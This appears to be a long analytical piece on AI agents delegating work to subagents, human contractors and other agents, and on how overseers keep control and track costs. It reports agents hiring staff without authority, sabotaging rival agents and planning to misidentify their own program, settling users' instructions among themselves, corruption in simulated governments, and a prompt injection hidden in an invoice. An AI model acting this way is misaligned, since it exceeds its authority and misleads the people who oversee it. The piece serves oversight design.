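| Stopping the work | The manager or the harness can end the session | The manager has to cancel under the agreed terms |
| Changing the task | The manager writes a new task description | Both sides have to agree to the change |
| Interests | The subagent earns nothing from the job | The contractor keeps whatever it does not spend on the job |
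| Records | They stay in the insurer's system | The contractor holds them and may keep them private |

Payment is probably the biggest difference between subagents and contractors. A subagent may check policies badly, but it gains nothing by doing so. A firm that charges $2 per check earns more if it skips half of them and nobody notices. The same goes for another company's AI agent, even one that runs on the same model as the manager, because that company writes the agent's instructions and collects the fee.

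### Shops that agents run

The best-documented cases of AI agents hiring people come from Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by putting them in charge of small businesses. Andon Labs and Anthropic set up an office shop run by an agent called Claudius. In the first phase, the designers decided who would do the physical work, writing in Claudius's instructions that people at Andon Labs would restock the shop for an hourly fee. Claudius chose its own suppliers, and Anthropic found that it was good at tracking down the unusual products customers wanted.

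Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase. Claudius still had no way to pay for anything, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. It also gained two AI colleagues: a chief executive called Seymour Cash, and Clothius, which designed and ordered merchandise. Anthropic added both, but someone who saw only the finished organization might have thought that Claudius had delegated the merchandise work to Clothius.

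Claudius once tried to hire a person on its own initiative. When an employee reported shoplifting, it offered them a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee said Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and it replied that the chief executive, Seymour Cash, would have to approve the job anyway. That might not have been much of a safeguard, since Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it denied.

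The two agents also nearly agreed to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions months ahead, a kind of contract banned by a 1958 US law, but an employee warned them in time. A bad contract may bind the manager's principal, whereas the manager can usually discard a bad handoff to a subagent.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and gave an agent called Luna much more freedom. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna got $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a muralist and hired staff. According to Andon Labs' account in blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna advertised for staff because it "knew that she needed them". The choice to hire was therefore Luna's, though an agent without a body could hardly have run a shop without staff. Andon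 Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so they are contractors only in the broad sense used here.

Luna has managed its workers erratically. It forgot to schedule anyone for opening day (SFist, 2026) but got someone to come in at the last minute. It also wrote an attendance policy and lost track of it. One worker was late to 17 of 23 shifts, and over several months Luna only gave warnings and arranged more training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

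Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. In the post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. A reporter for SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), thought people still had to approve every decision. The dismissal suggests that people are closely involved in at least the serious decisions. By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and its sales were far below the cost of its tokens.

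The SFGate reporter also tried to buy a soda from the clerk, who said that customers had to pay Luna over a telephone. Luna misheard the order before taking the payment. A bureau-shaping manager would be expected to let a clerk take payments, so this counts slightly against the conjecture, unless Andon Labs required the arrangement. The clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the shop floor unattended. That may well be better for the shop, but it shows that Luna has much less direct control over a person than it would over a subagent.

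Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has a similar arrangement. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that the café's agent, Mona, received a lease, some money and instructions to run the café profitably, and concluded that it needed a human worker. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, adds that the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. Subagents handle procurement, logistics and messages to customers.

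Mona made poor purchases at first. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, which would probably have made the eggs explode. PBS reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening in mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money spent had gone on one-time setup costs.

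These cases show that agents will hire people when they have the means, but they tell us almost nothing about which tasks agents prefer. Luna and Mona hired staff to stock shelves and make coffee because the agents couldn't do that work themselves. It would be better evidence if an agent paid an outside firm to do work it could have done itself for less, such as bookkeeping, while it kept the planning.

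### Hiring through a marketplace

RentAHuman is a website where agents can hire people directly. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* explains that people list their location, skills and hourly rate, and software can then search for, book and pay them. Most of the jobs are physical, such as collecting parcels or taking photographs.

People probably still post most of the jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of them and found that 99 (32.7%) came through channels meant for software. Even for those 99, we can't tell whether an agent decided to hire someone or a person told it to.

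Finding applicants does not guarantee that anyone does the work. In *Rent-a-Human*, Landes describes a $40 job to collect a parcel that attracted 30 applicants but had still not been done. The site holds the client's payment in escrow until the worker finishes. This protects the client only if someone can tell whether the worker did the job properly. A photograph can show that a worker collected a parcel, but an agent that hires someone to attend a meeting will struggle to find out how carefully they listened.

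### Agents that buy from other agents

If the contractor is also an AI agent, software can handle the whole transaction. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. To buy services such as restaurant meals and home improvements, the customers' agents searched for a business, exchanged messages with it, considered its offer and paid. All the models strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as better quality.

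A claims manager with this weakness might hire whichever loss adjuster answered first, which would be poor purchasing rather than bureau-shaping. The customers' agents had to buy from someone, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have bought services they didn't need.

Competition between contractors may not keep prices down either. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, cites studies of laboratory and real markets in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners. If five AI contractors quoted the insurer nearly the same price for date checks, the manager could not assume the price was fair.

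### Which work is safe to contract out

Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI could make coordination inside a company so cheap that a few large firms replace many specialized ones. An insurer in that economy would use more subagents and fewer contractors. But agents could also make it cheaper to find suppliers and compare prices, which favours contracting out, so the overall effect on contracting is hard to predict.

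Contracts with contractors are incomplete because nobody can write down in advance what should happen in every situation. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers face the same problem when they train an AI agent, since no reward covers everything they want. The manager's own mandate therefore leaves out part of what the insurer wants, and when the manager hires a firm, the contract leaves out part of what the manager wants as well.

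*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that a private contractor working for a government will cut costs even where this damages quality that the contract doesn't cover, because the contractor keeps the savings. The paper's case for keeping work in-house is strongest where such damage would be serious.

An invented example shows why checking matters so much. A firm charges the insurer $100 for a batch of 1,000 date checks. Careful work costs the firm $60 and careless work costs it $20. The manager refuses to pay if it discovers careless work, which happens with probability *q*. The firm earns $40 if it is careful. If it is careless, it earns on average

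100(1 − *q*) − 20

dollars. Careful work therefore pays better only if *q* is above 0.4.

Date checks pass this test easily. Suppose a careless firm gets one date in ten wrong and the manager rechecks ten at random. The chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, so the firm earns only about $15 by being careless.

Suppose the firm has to judge whether a burst pipe or years of neglect ruined a kitchen, for the same fee and at the same costs. A careless report can look just as convincing as a careful one. If the manager catches only one in five careless reports, the firm earns $60 on average from careless work. The insurer would have to raise the fee above $200 to make careful work more profitable.

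The prospect of future work could also keep the firm honest. Economists call this a relational contract, an informal understanding that holds because both sides want to keep working together. In the kitchen example, getting caught would have to lose the firm more than $100 in future profit, or at least three more jobs at $40 each. But a manager that starts each session with no memory of the last cannot credibly threaten to withhold future work. Luna forgot its own attendance policy, so even a manager with memory may fail to follow through.

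This suggests that a manager should decide what to contract out by how easily it can check the result. Much routine work is easy to check, and so is safest to contract out, but some is hard to check. If a firm searches old files for an earlier claim and finds nothing, the manager can confirm that only by repeating the search. Some very difficult work, on the other hand, is easy to check. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem wrote their proof in Lean, which checks proofs automatically, so the insurer could safely have bought that proof from a stranger.

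Some routine work is hard to check, which allows another test for bureau-shaping. A manager that is avoiding routine work would contract out both the date checks and the file search. One that is choosing only on cost and quality would contract out the date checks if the price were low enough, but would keep the file search or give it to a subagent whose steps the harness can log.

### The European Commission's outside offices

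Contracting out can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. In the 1990s, the European Commission had more programmes than its staff could manage, so it paid outside firms, known as technical assistance offices, to run parts of them. A committee of independent experts examined several of these arrangements in its *First Report on Allegations regarding Fraud, Mismanagement and Nepotism in the European Commission* (1999). In an aid programme for Mediterranean countries, the Commission had handed management to an outside organization whose board included the heads of two firms that won contracts from the programme.

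A contractor also ran the office for the Leonardo da Vinci training programme. The committee found that the commissioner in charge, Édith Cresson, had failed to act on serious irregularities she knew about. Other commissioners said they had been unaware of problems their own departments knew well. The committee wrote that it was becoming hard to find anyone with "even the slightest sense of responsibility". The whole Commission resigned within hours of the report.

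An AI manager could put the insurer's director in much the same position. If the manager hires a firm to assess claims, and the firm hires others, the director may truthfully say that nobody told them why the firm rejected a claim. The director would then depend on the manager for an explanation, which it may not have either, because the firm holds the records.

The comparison is weaker on motives. The Commission was short of staff, so its use of contractors doesn't show that officials disliked routine management. An AI manager that needs more office work done can usually start another subagent, so it has less excuse for using contractors. Favouritism also contributed to the Commission's fall, and an AI manager has no friends or relatives to hire. But it can't resign or lose a pension, so a person has to take any responsibility it fails to take.

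### Who is legally answerable

American law already allows software to make binding contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-Sign Act adds that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. If an insurer's AI manager hires a loss adjuster within its authority, the insurer normally owes the fee, and the AI manager is not a party to the contract.

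The harder cases arise when an agent exceeds its authority, as Claudius did with the security job. Hadfield and Koh explain that under ordinary agency law, a principal is responsible for what its agent had actual or apparent authority to do. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's behaviour gives the other side good reason to believe the agent can act. These rules were written for human agents, and Hadfield and Koh doubt they will work well when the mandate is as vague as "go make $1 million".

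A contractor may also harm somebody else. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, a company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, though it may be if it chose the contractor carelessly or had a duty that the law does not let it pass on. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work, so Andon Labs' decision to employ Luna's staff itself makes responsibility clearer. The European Union's Solvency II directive keeps an insurer fully responsible for its regulatory obligations even when it outsources a function.

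A company also cannot easily blame its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to settle the remaining uncertainty. Governments could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does, or they could make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, with assets that a court can seize. Registration gives the insurer a strong reason to watch what its AI manager signs, though Hadfield and Koh note that the law rarely holds people liable for things they could not foresee or prevent. Personhood might weaken that reason, because the insurer could give the agent few assets, and an unpaid contractor or wronged customer would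 have to sue the agent rather than the insurer.

Under existing law, the insurer can reduce its risk by limiting the contracts its manager may sign. It should also tell contractors about the limit, because a limit they could not have known about may not protect the insurer from a claim of apparent authority.

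## What humans can still see and correct

A limit on what the manager may sign protects the insurer only if somebody notices when the manager exceeds it. The director of the claims office reads a monthly report that the manager writes from its subagents' summaries, so the director is even further from the claim files than the manager is.

### How much reaches the director

Suppose a subagent reports to a deputy, the deputy to the manager, and the manager to the director. If each handoff keeps 80% of the relevant facts (an invented figure) and the losses at each handoff are independent, then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the facts reach the director.

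Real summaries drop facts selectively. A good one leaves out only what the reader doesn't need, so the director could get half the facts and still have all the important ones. But if every layer runs on the same model, they may all treat the same kind of detail as unimportant. Once a subagent leaves out its doubt about an altered invoice date, nobody further up can put it back.

The depth of the tree therefore matters. Anthropic (2026) introduced nested subagents in Claude Code in June, with a limit of five layers. In July it switched nesting off by default and added the cap of 20 running subagents, as Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports. Nesting is now on again, with a default limit of three layers, which users can change. Three layers mean four upward handoffs, counting the main agent's report to the user. With the same invented figure, 41% of the facts would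 reach the user. With five layers and six handoffs, 26% would.

According to Anthropic, only the top-level subagent's summary returns to the user in an ordinary interactive session. Subagents also have no tool for asking the user questions. A subagent that encounters an ambiguous policy has to guess or mention the problem in its summary. It can trigger a permission request, which identifies the subagent, but the user can only approve or deny a particular action.

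The missing facts still exist, though. Claude Code shows the whole tree of running subagents in a panel, and the user can open their transcripts, but the director will learn about the altered invoice only if someone reads them.

### When agents hold different facts

A missing fact does the most harm when it would have changed the decision. In August 2026, Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy. The facts all the agents shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that should have led the group to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

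Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. A majority of the four agents picked the right option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the choice itself was easy. Random voting would have picked the right option about 31% of the time, counting ties as failures, so most of the groups apparently gained little from talking.

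Suppose four subagents investigate an insurance claim for a house fire. All of them know that the policy is new and the customer is in debt. One has also read the fire brigade's finding that a faulty boiler started the fire. If that subagent never mentions the boiler, or drops the point when the others disagree, the group refuses a valid claim. Anthropic notes that groups of people fail in much the same way, because their discussions settle on what everyone already knows.

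The experiment shows that agents can hold all the facts between them and still fail to pool them. It doesn't show whether a hierarchy would do better, because none of the four agents was in charge. An orchestrator that received every fact would be like the single agent that was nearly always right. But an orchestrator usually receives summaries, and a subagent that has seen only its own part of the case may not realize that it holds the decisive fact. Researchers could test this by giving the same facts to four subagents, letting an orchestrator decide from their summaries, and varying the length limit on the summaries.

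Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to the manager's position. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could observe only through reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%.

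A better model is therefore better at judging reports from its subordinates. But it could catch the liar only because the scouts' reports overlapped, so that a lie eventually contradicted an honest report. A manager that gives each claim to one subagent has no second report to compare. The insurer could have a second subagent, preferably on a different model, also handle one claim in twenty, which would add roughly 5% to the cost of reading the files.

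Telling the manager to be more suspicious would not solve both problems. The manager might catch more lies, but it could also dismiss the only subagent with information about the boiler.

### Who drafts the decision

Even a director who receives all the facts may lose influence over what the office does. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that practical power moves to whoever routes information and drafts the choices, while formal authority stays with the person at the top. Niu draws the argument from three episodes in the history of Imperial China:

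- Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. After that, the emperor could not expect anyone to contradict the chancellor.
- Under the Tang, emperors had palace eunuchs carry urgent military papers because the civil service was slow. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first.
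- The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 so that he could take every decision himself. There was too much paperwork for one person, so secretaries began attaching a draft reply to each document. The emperor could rewrite the drafts but usually approved them.

The Ming secretaries are the closest match to an AI manager. If the manager sends the director a well-written recommendation to refuse a claim, the director can agree in a few seconds, but to disagree must open the file and work through it again. A bureau-shaping manager would keep this drafting and routing for itself. But a manager with no preference about its work could gain the same influence, because somebody has to write the drafts and the director is busy.

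Niu also looks for signs of this in data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. As a government put more of its services online, a public database became less likely to record any AI failure in that country the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the United Nations' 0-to-1 index of online services went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in that likelihood. Niu suggests that smooth digital administration may keep failures out of public view.

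This evidence is weak because there are only 80 observations and the main estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Another version reaches the 5% level but uses only 48 observations from six countries. Niu concedes that the data cannot rule out the simpler explanation that these governments are safer. The larger problem is that an index of online services doesn't measure who routes papers or drafts decisions, whether a person or an AI.

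Niu chose the historical cases to illustrate the mechanism, so they show that power can move this way but not how often it does. Niu also points to Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated system demanded money from welfare recipients and left them to prove that they didn't owe it. The harm built up for a long time before the government responded. Robodebt had no AI manager, but it shows how failures in a digital system can go unnoticed.

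The insurer could test the argument by giving the director 200 old claims, each with a draft recommendation to pay or refuse, assigned at random. If the director pays 80% of the claims with a favourable draft and 50% of those with an unfavourable one, the draft changes the outcome in about 30% of cases. If the two rates are the same, the director is still making the decisions.

Anthropic has watched agents settle a question that their users would probably have wanted to settle themselves. It gave three agents on the same model conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first about the others, but they soon began to sabotage one another. One agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's version, which would also have misled any person who checked.

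Mythos 5 behaved better, and 98% of its 120 episodes ended in a truce. In several of them, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. This may have been sensible, but the losing users' instructions lapsed because of an agreement those users had no part in. The agents were equals, so the experiment can't show whether an orchestrator would do the same if two departments gave it conflicting instructions.

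### Dividing authority among agents

The insurer might try to restrain its manager by giving other agents the power to audit it. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) tested several ways of dividing authority in simulated governments, with AI agents playing institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a court.

The three templates are not meant to represent real countries. The "communist" one has 21 agents and concentrates power in the executive. The "socialist" one has 23, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a national labour council. The "federal" one has 28, with separate branches of government, an audit office and courts.

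An AI judge examined 28,112 segments of the transcripts for abuses such as bribery, falsified records and blocked audits. A run counted as a failure if any segment contained a sufficiently serious abuse. The table gives the share of runs that failed, with the share containing severe corruption in brackets.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% (50%) | 30% (10%) | 75% (16.7%) |
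| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% (10%) | 10% (0%) | 80% (40%) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% (60%) | 70% (30%) | 90% (50%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% (70%) | 100% (80%) | 90% (70%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% (80%) | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) |

The federal template, with its formal checks and balances, was not reliably safer. With Claude it failed in eight runs out of ten, compared with four for the communist template and one for the socialist. The difference between eight and four could easily be chance, but the difference between eight and one is harder to attribute to chance.

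Vedanta and Kumaraguru's results only partly support their conclusion that, except for models that fail almost everywhere, the structure of authority matters more than the choice of model. Even without Qwen3.5-4B, which failed in every run, the failure rate under the socialist template ranged from 10% with Claude to 100% with two of the Qwen models. That gap is wider than any difference between templates for a single model.

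The templates also differ in their roles, economies and number of agents, so the division of authority may not explain the results. A government with more agents may produce more text, which gives the judge more chances to find the single segment needed to count a run as a failure. Each combination of model and template had only 8 to 12 runs. The judge was fairly reliable. On 200 segments also rated by people, the raters agreed with 82% of the abuses it flagged, and it caught 74% of the abuses they identified.

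The study's main lesson for the claims office is not to rely on job titles. An agent called the auditor may not restrain the manager, especially if both run on the same model and share its weaknesses. Written rules may not be enough either. Vedanta and Kumaraguru added short safeguards, such as a charter banning bribes and collusion, which helped in some settings but did not consistently prevent severe failures.

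### How delegation can make checking easier

Delegation can also help a supervisor spot mistakes, because an agent that delegates has to write down what it wants. An agent that does the whole job alone may never put a mistaken assumption into words. When GPT-5 confused a novel with a song in the earlier experiment, its final answer was just a wrong year, but its task description asked about a song. Anyone who compared that description with the original question could have spotted the mistake.

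Workers with narrow jobs are also easier to check. If a subagent can only read policy records and report whether a policy was in force, a person can verify its answer in a minute, and the worst it can do is get the answer wrong. Developers can limit a Claude Code subagent to a short list of tools. They can also add a script that checks each command before it runs and, for instance, blocks any database query that would change the data.

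Separating execution from judgment can limit the damage from a malicious document. A forged invoice might contain a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to approve the claim. If a subagent with no access to payments reads the invoice, the instruction can't trigger a payment directly, but it could still end up in the subagent's summary and mislead the manager. Claude Code scans subagents' final reports and flags text that imitates its own system messages, but it doesn't check whether the content is malicious.

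Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue more broadly that AI can make an organization more transparent, as earlier digital systems did by keeping complete and searchable records. They blame the people who designed the AI system or the institution around it when nobody answers for what the system does. They also argue that staff can check a system by comparing its inputs with its outputs, without understanding how the model works. The paper does not test this argument in an experiment, and it is more convincing for checking dates than for judgments that are hard to verify, such as what ruined a kitchen.

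These records help only if somebody reads them. The hundred claim files in the earlier example come to about 375,000 words, which would take a person 25 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The director therefore has to sample, which finds common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the office settles 1,000 claims a month and the director opens the full records of 30, chosen at random. If the subagents mishandle 5% of claims, the director has a 79% chance of seeing at least one bad case. If they mishandle 1%, the chance is only 26%, and the director would need to open about 260 records to raise it to 95%. The director should draw the sample personally, because a manager that chose the cases might pick the ones it had already checked.

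### Where existing procedures fall short

Large organizations already have procedures for approving new technology. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed officials at six German public agencies about these procedures. Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each had their own unit or specialist. These reviewers were often outside the department running the project and had the power to veto it. Project teams consulted them when something changed, such as the kind of data or the stage of deployment. Once the specialists had approved a project, oversight mostly stopped.

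Teams often had an adversarial relationship with the compliance staff, and some cut back their plans before the staff saw them. Only one of the six officials worked somewhere with a dedicated AI body that had formal authority.

An AI manager could expand beyond what this kind of approval covered without breaking any rule. Suppose the insurer's data protection officer approves the manager in January. In March, the manager creates a permanent subagent that collects medical reports from injury claims. In Claude Code, this can take just one new text file, which usually starts working within seconds. The officer isn't consulted because nobody has launched a project. The claims, IT and finance departments may each assume that one of the others is supervising the new subagent. The German officials often described similar confusion in their existing digital projects.

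Schmitz and colleagues recommend continuous oversight, with some central coordination but much of the responsibility moved to the departments that use the agents. They also advise developers to design the controls with non-technical staff, in the language those staff use at work. But the officials they interviewed said that employees outside the digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and already saw supervising imperfect software as a burden. An insurer that asks its claims handlers to supervise agents would have to take other work off them.

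Six interviews are limited evidence. All the officials had taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated, and they described procedures designed for older digital systems. A private insurer may already monitor its software more closely than a ministry does.

### Ways to keep control

The director must be able to inspect any part of the delegation tree without going through the manager, and to stop any part that goes wrong. Claude Code already supports some of this. It saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file. In November, Anthropic (2026) added a list from which users can reopen finished subagents and send them messages. It also added a notice that appears when the automatic safety check returns no result for a subagent's action. Previously, the main view didn't show when this happened. Automatic checks of this kind also monitored the 1,000-agent team, where no person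 could have followed every step.

Access to records doesn't help once they have been deleted. Claude Code deletes subagents' transcripts after 30 days by default, so a director who reads the March report on April 5 and wants to look into a claim from March 2 would find no transcripts. The insurer should choose a longer period and keep copies that the manager cannot edit. The insurer's right to see a contractor's records has to be in the contract.

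Niu proposes recording what an AI system left out as well as what it used. A recommendation to refuse a claim would come with a list of the documents the manager had found but set aside, with a short reason for each. If the fire brigade's finding appeared on that list as "duplicate", the director would know to check it. The list would still omit any document that a subagent never passed to the manager, so the subagents would need to keep such lists too.

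Permissions should narrow at each level. The manager might be allowed to recommend payments, its deputies to read claim files and add notes, and the subagents below them to read only the file they are working on. In Claude Code, subagents inherit many of the main agent's tools unless someone restricts them. OpenClaw, another agent system, doesn't give agents at the lowest level the tools to start workers, and it records each worker's role and scope of control when the worker starts.

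Limits on the number of workers need care because systems count them differently. By default, OpenClaw lets each agent have five active workers, so if the insurer allowed three layers, the tree could contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 workers. Claude Code's limit of 20 covers a whole session, so it allows fewer workers even though the number is higher. Spending limits provide a separate check.

A person should approve new permanent subagents and new contractors. Approving every temporary subagent would be impractical, but permanent ones are rarer and affect how later sessions work. The insurer could keep the files that define permanent subagents in a folder the manager can't change without a signature. Claude Code also lets administrators install definitions that take priority over any others with the same name. Approval matters even more for contractors, because their contracts are harder to undo.

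The person approving these requests could end up like the Ming emperor, signing whatever arrives. Niu suggests that for high-stakes decisions, the software should make the approver look at the evidence or write down a reason before it accepts the approval. This slows the work, which is another reason to require approval only for lasting changes.

Finally, each branch of the tree needs a named person responsible for it. Schmitz and Bryson argue that this has to be a human because somebody can rewrite software's memory and responses to incentives at any time, so penalties cannot reliably deter it. In the claims office, the head of motor claims might answer for the subagents that check car policies and for any loss adjusters the AI manager hires to inspect cars.

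Naming someone could also make things worse. Schmitz and Bryson repeat the researcher Madeleine Elish's warning about "moral crumple zones", where a person takes the blame for a system they had no real power to control. The insurer will only have decided in advance whom to blame unless the head of motor claims has access to the subagents' records, time to read some of them and the authority to shut the branch down.

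## Accounting for money and computation across the delegation tree

The head of motor claims also needs to know what the branch costs, but the AI manager's own token use is a poor guide. Delegation moves spending from the manager to its subagents and contractors, so the manager can use fewer tokens every month while the spending it directs stays the same or grows. Dunleavy similarly distinguished an agency's own running costs from the money it passes on to others. A ministry that hands off its routine work can have low running costs and still control a lot of spending.

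### One decision in three sets of accounts

In the earlier delegation model, a batch of date checks costs 10 cents if the manager does it. If the manager delegates it, the handoff and checking cost 3 cents, the subagent costs 6 and the extra errors cost 3 on average. Delegating therefore costs an average of 12 cents, but it looks like a saving if the accounts leave out either the errors or the handoff and checking.

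| Accounts | What they include | Keeping the batch | Delegating it | Decision they encourage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's own line | The manager's tokens | 10 | 3 | Delegate |
| System's bill | The manager's and subagent's tokens | 10 | 9 | Delegate |
| Full cost | All tokens and the extra errors | 10 | 12 | Keep |

Over 1,000 batches, delegating appears to save $70 on the manager's own line and $10 on the system's bill, but the insurer loses $20 overall. An insurer that judges its manager by the manager's own token use will therefore encourage over-delegation, even if the manager has no distaste for routine work.

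The system's bill could mislead even a careful director because it covers every token and looks complete, but it leaves out the cost of errors. If a subagent misses an expired policy, the insurer pays a claim it didn't owe. The money comes out of the settlements budget, so somebody has to trace the payment back to the batch. Such errors are also rare. In the example, delegating causes one extra $30 mistake per 1,000 batches on average, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 batches will contain none. The director should therefore charge for errors at an estimated rate, based on checks over many months.

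It is easy to mistake the manager's own figure for the total. In one mode of Anthropic's developer tools, the "usage" field counts the main agent but not its subagents, while other fields carry a running total. A dashboard built on "usage" would show 3 cents for the delegated batch.

A manager is not necessarily delegating too much when its own line in the accounts shrinks or the total grows. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, describes how fast usage can rise for other reasons. A better measure is the full cost per settled claim, compared across claims of similar difficulty. This should fall if the manager delegates well and rise if it delegates work it could have done more cheaply itself.

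### Where the spending goes

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on the 500 software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. The average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost. In a closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading stored context was the largest expense in every phase of the work, even though it was billed at a discount.

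Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest of the four runs to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly. But all of these agents worked alone, so the study did not measure how much delegation adds.

Figures for teams of agents come mostly from individual companies. SoluTerminal, which makes software for running coding agents side by side, published its own figures for November 1 to 8 in *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (2026). Turns started by another agent's message accounted for 57% of its Claude usage, measured in weighted tokens rather than dollars, and turns started by people accounted for about 20%.

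The 57% includes messages that assigned useful work, so it doesn't measure waste. But some of the roughly 7,800 messages the agents sent one another in eight days only repeated what others had said. When a message from one agent started another's turn, the median context was about 500,000 tokens. At the GPT-6.1-Sol rates given earlier, rereading that context costs 5 cents at the discounted rate and $1 at the full rate. Accounts that list spending by agent would charge this to the agent that received the message, although the sender caused it.

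SoluTerminal's agents also waited for other agents to give permission. The company partly blames these waits for a fall in merged code changes from 33 a day to about 12, though it had a disk failure in the same week. It has since replaced one kind of permission message with an automatic lock on shared machines. If a simple lock can do the job, agents don't need to use tokens to grant permission.

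A developer writing as rulestack, in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, reports that a single prompt kept a team of agents working for 23 hours. The lead agent's 22 long-lived teammates used 2.34 billion of those tokens, about two-thirds, which a count of the lead agent's usage alone would have left out.

Delegation can raise or lower costs, as the earlier comparisons showed. In 288 code searches by the developer yunany90, Claude Code cost 74% to 221% more when told to use subagents, and it did not find more.

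### Runaway spending

Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* reports that companies using Claude Code spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day, with 90% of users below $30. Excessive use tends to come from a few runs. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* found that 52 of the 3,808 sessions in one company's archive used half of all the input tokens. Those sessions used a mode that restarts the model almost immediately after each turn, so it kept rereading its context while it waited for something to finish.

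*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) is the best collection of such cases, documenting 63 budget overruns in open-source agent projects. Its full catalogue has 110 entries, including requests for missing budget controls. Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a failing step, account for 27 of them, and delegation to several agents at once accounts for 11. Khan searched for reports of cost problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

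Larger losses appear in secondhand reports. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent hit a corrupted record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, running up a bill of about $50,000. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that one prompt led an agent to start 826 child tasks, at an estimated cost of $78,000. If that is right, the average task cost about $94, so a $100 limit per task might have prevented very little of the spending.

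### One budget for the whole tree

A limit on the total works better if every subagent's budget comes out of its parent's. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness in which the parent lends each child some "fuel". The harness refuses a loan larger than what the parent has left, and a loan returns to the parent when the child retires. The harness's budget guarantee covers only one batch of loans at a time.

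The rule can be written as

parent's own spending + sum of its children's budgets ≤ parent's budget.

A manager with $1 might spend 20 cents itself and give its two deputies 50 and 30 cents. The first deputy might then spend 10 cents and give 40 to subagents. If each agent's own spending plus what it gives out never exceeds what it received, the whole tree can't spend more than $1, however many layers it has. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this and includes retries, which draw on the same pool. The harness can check a planned tree before it calls any model.

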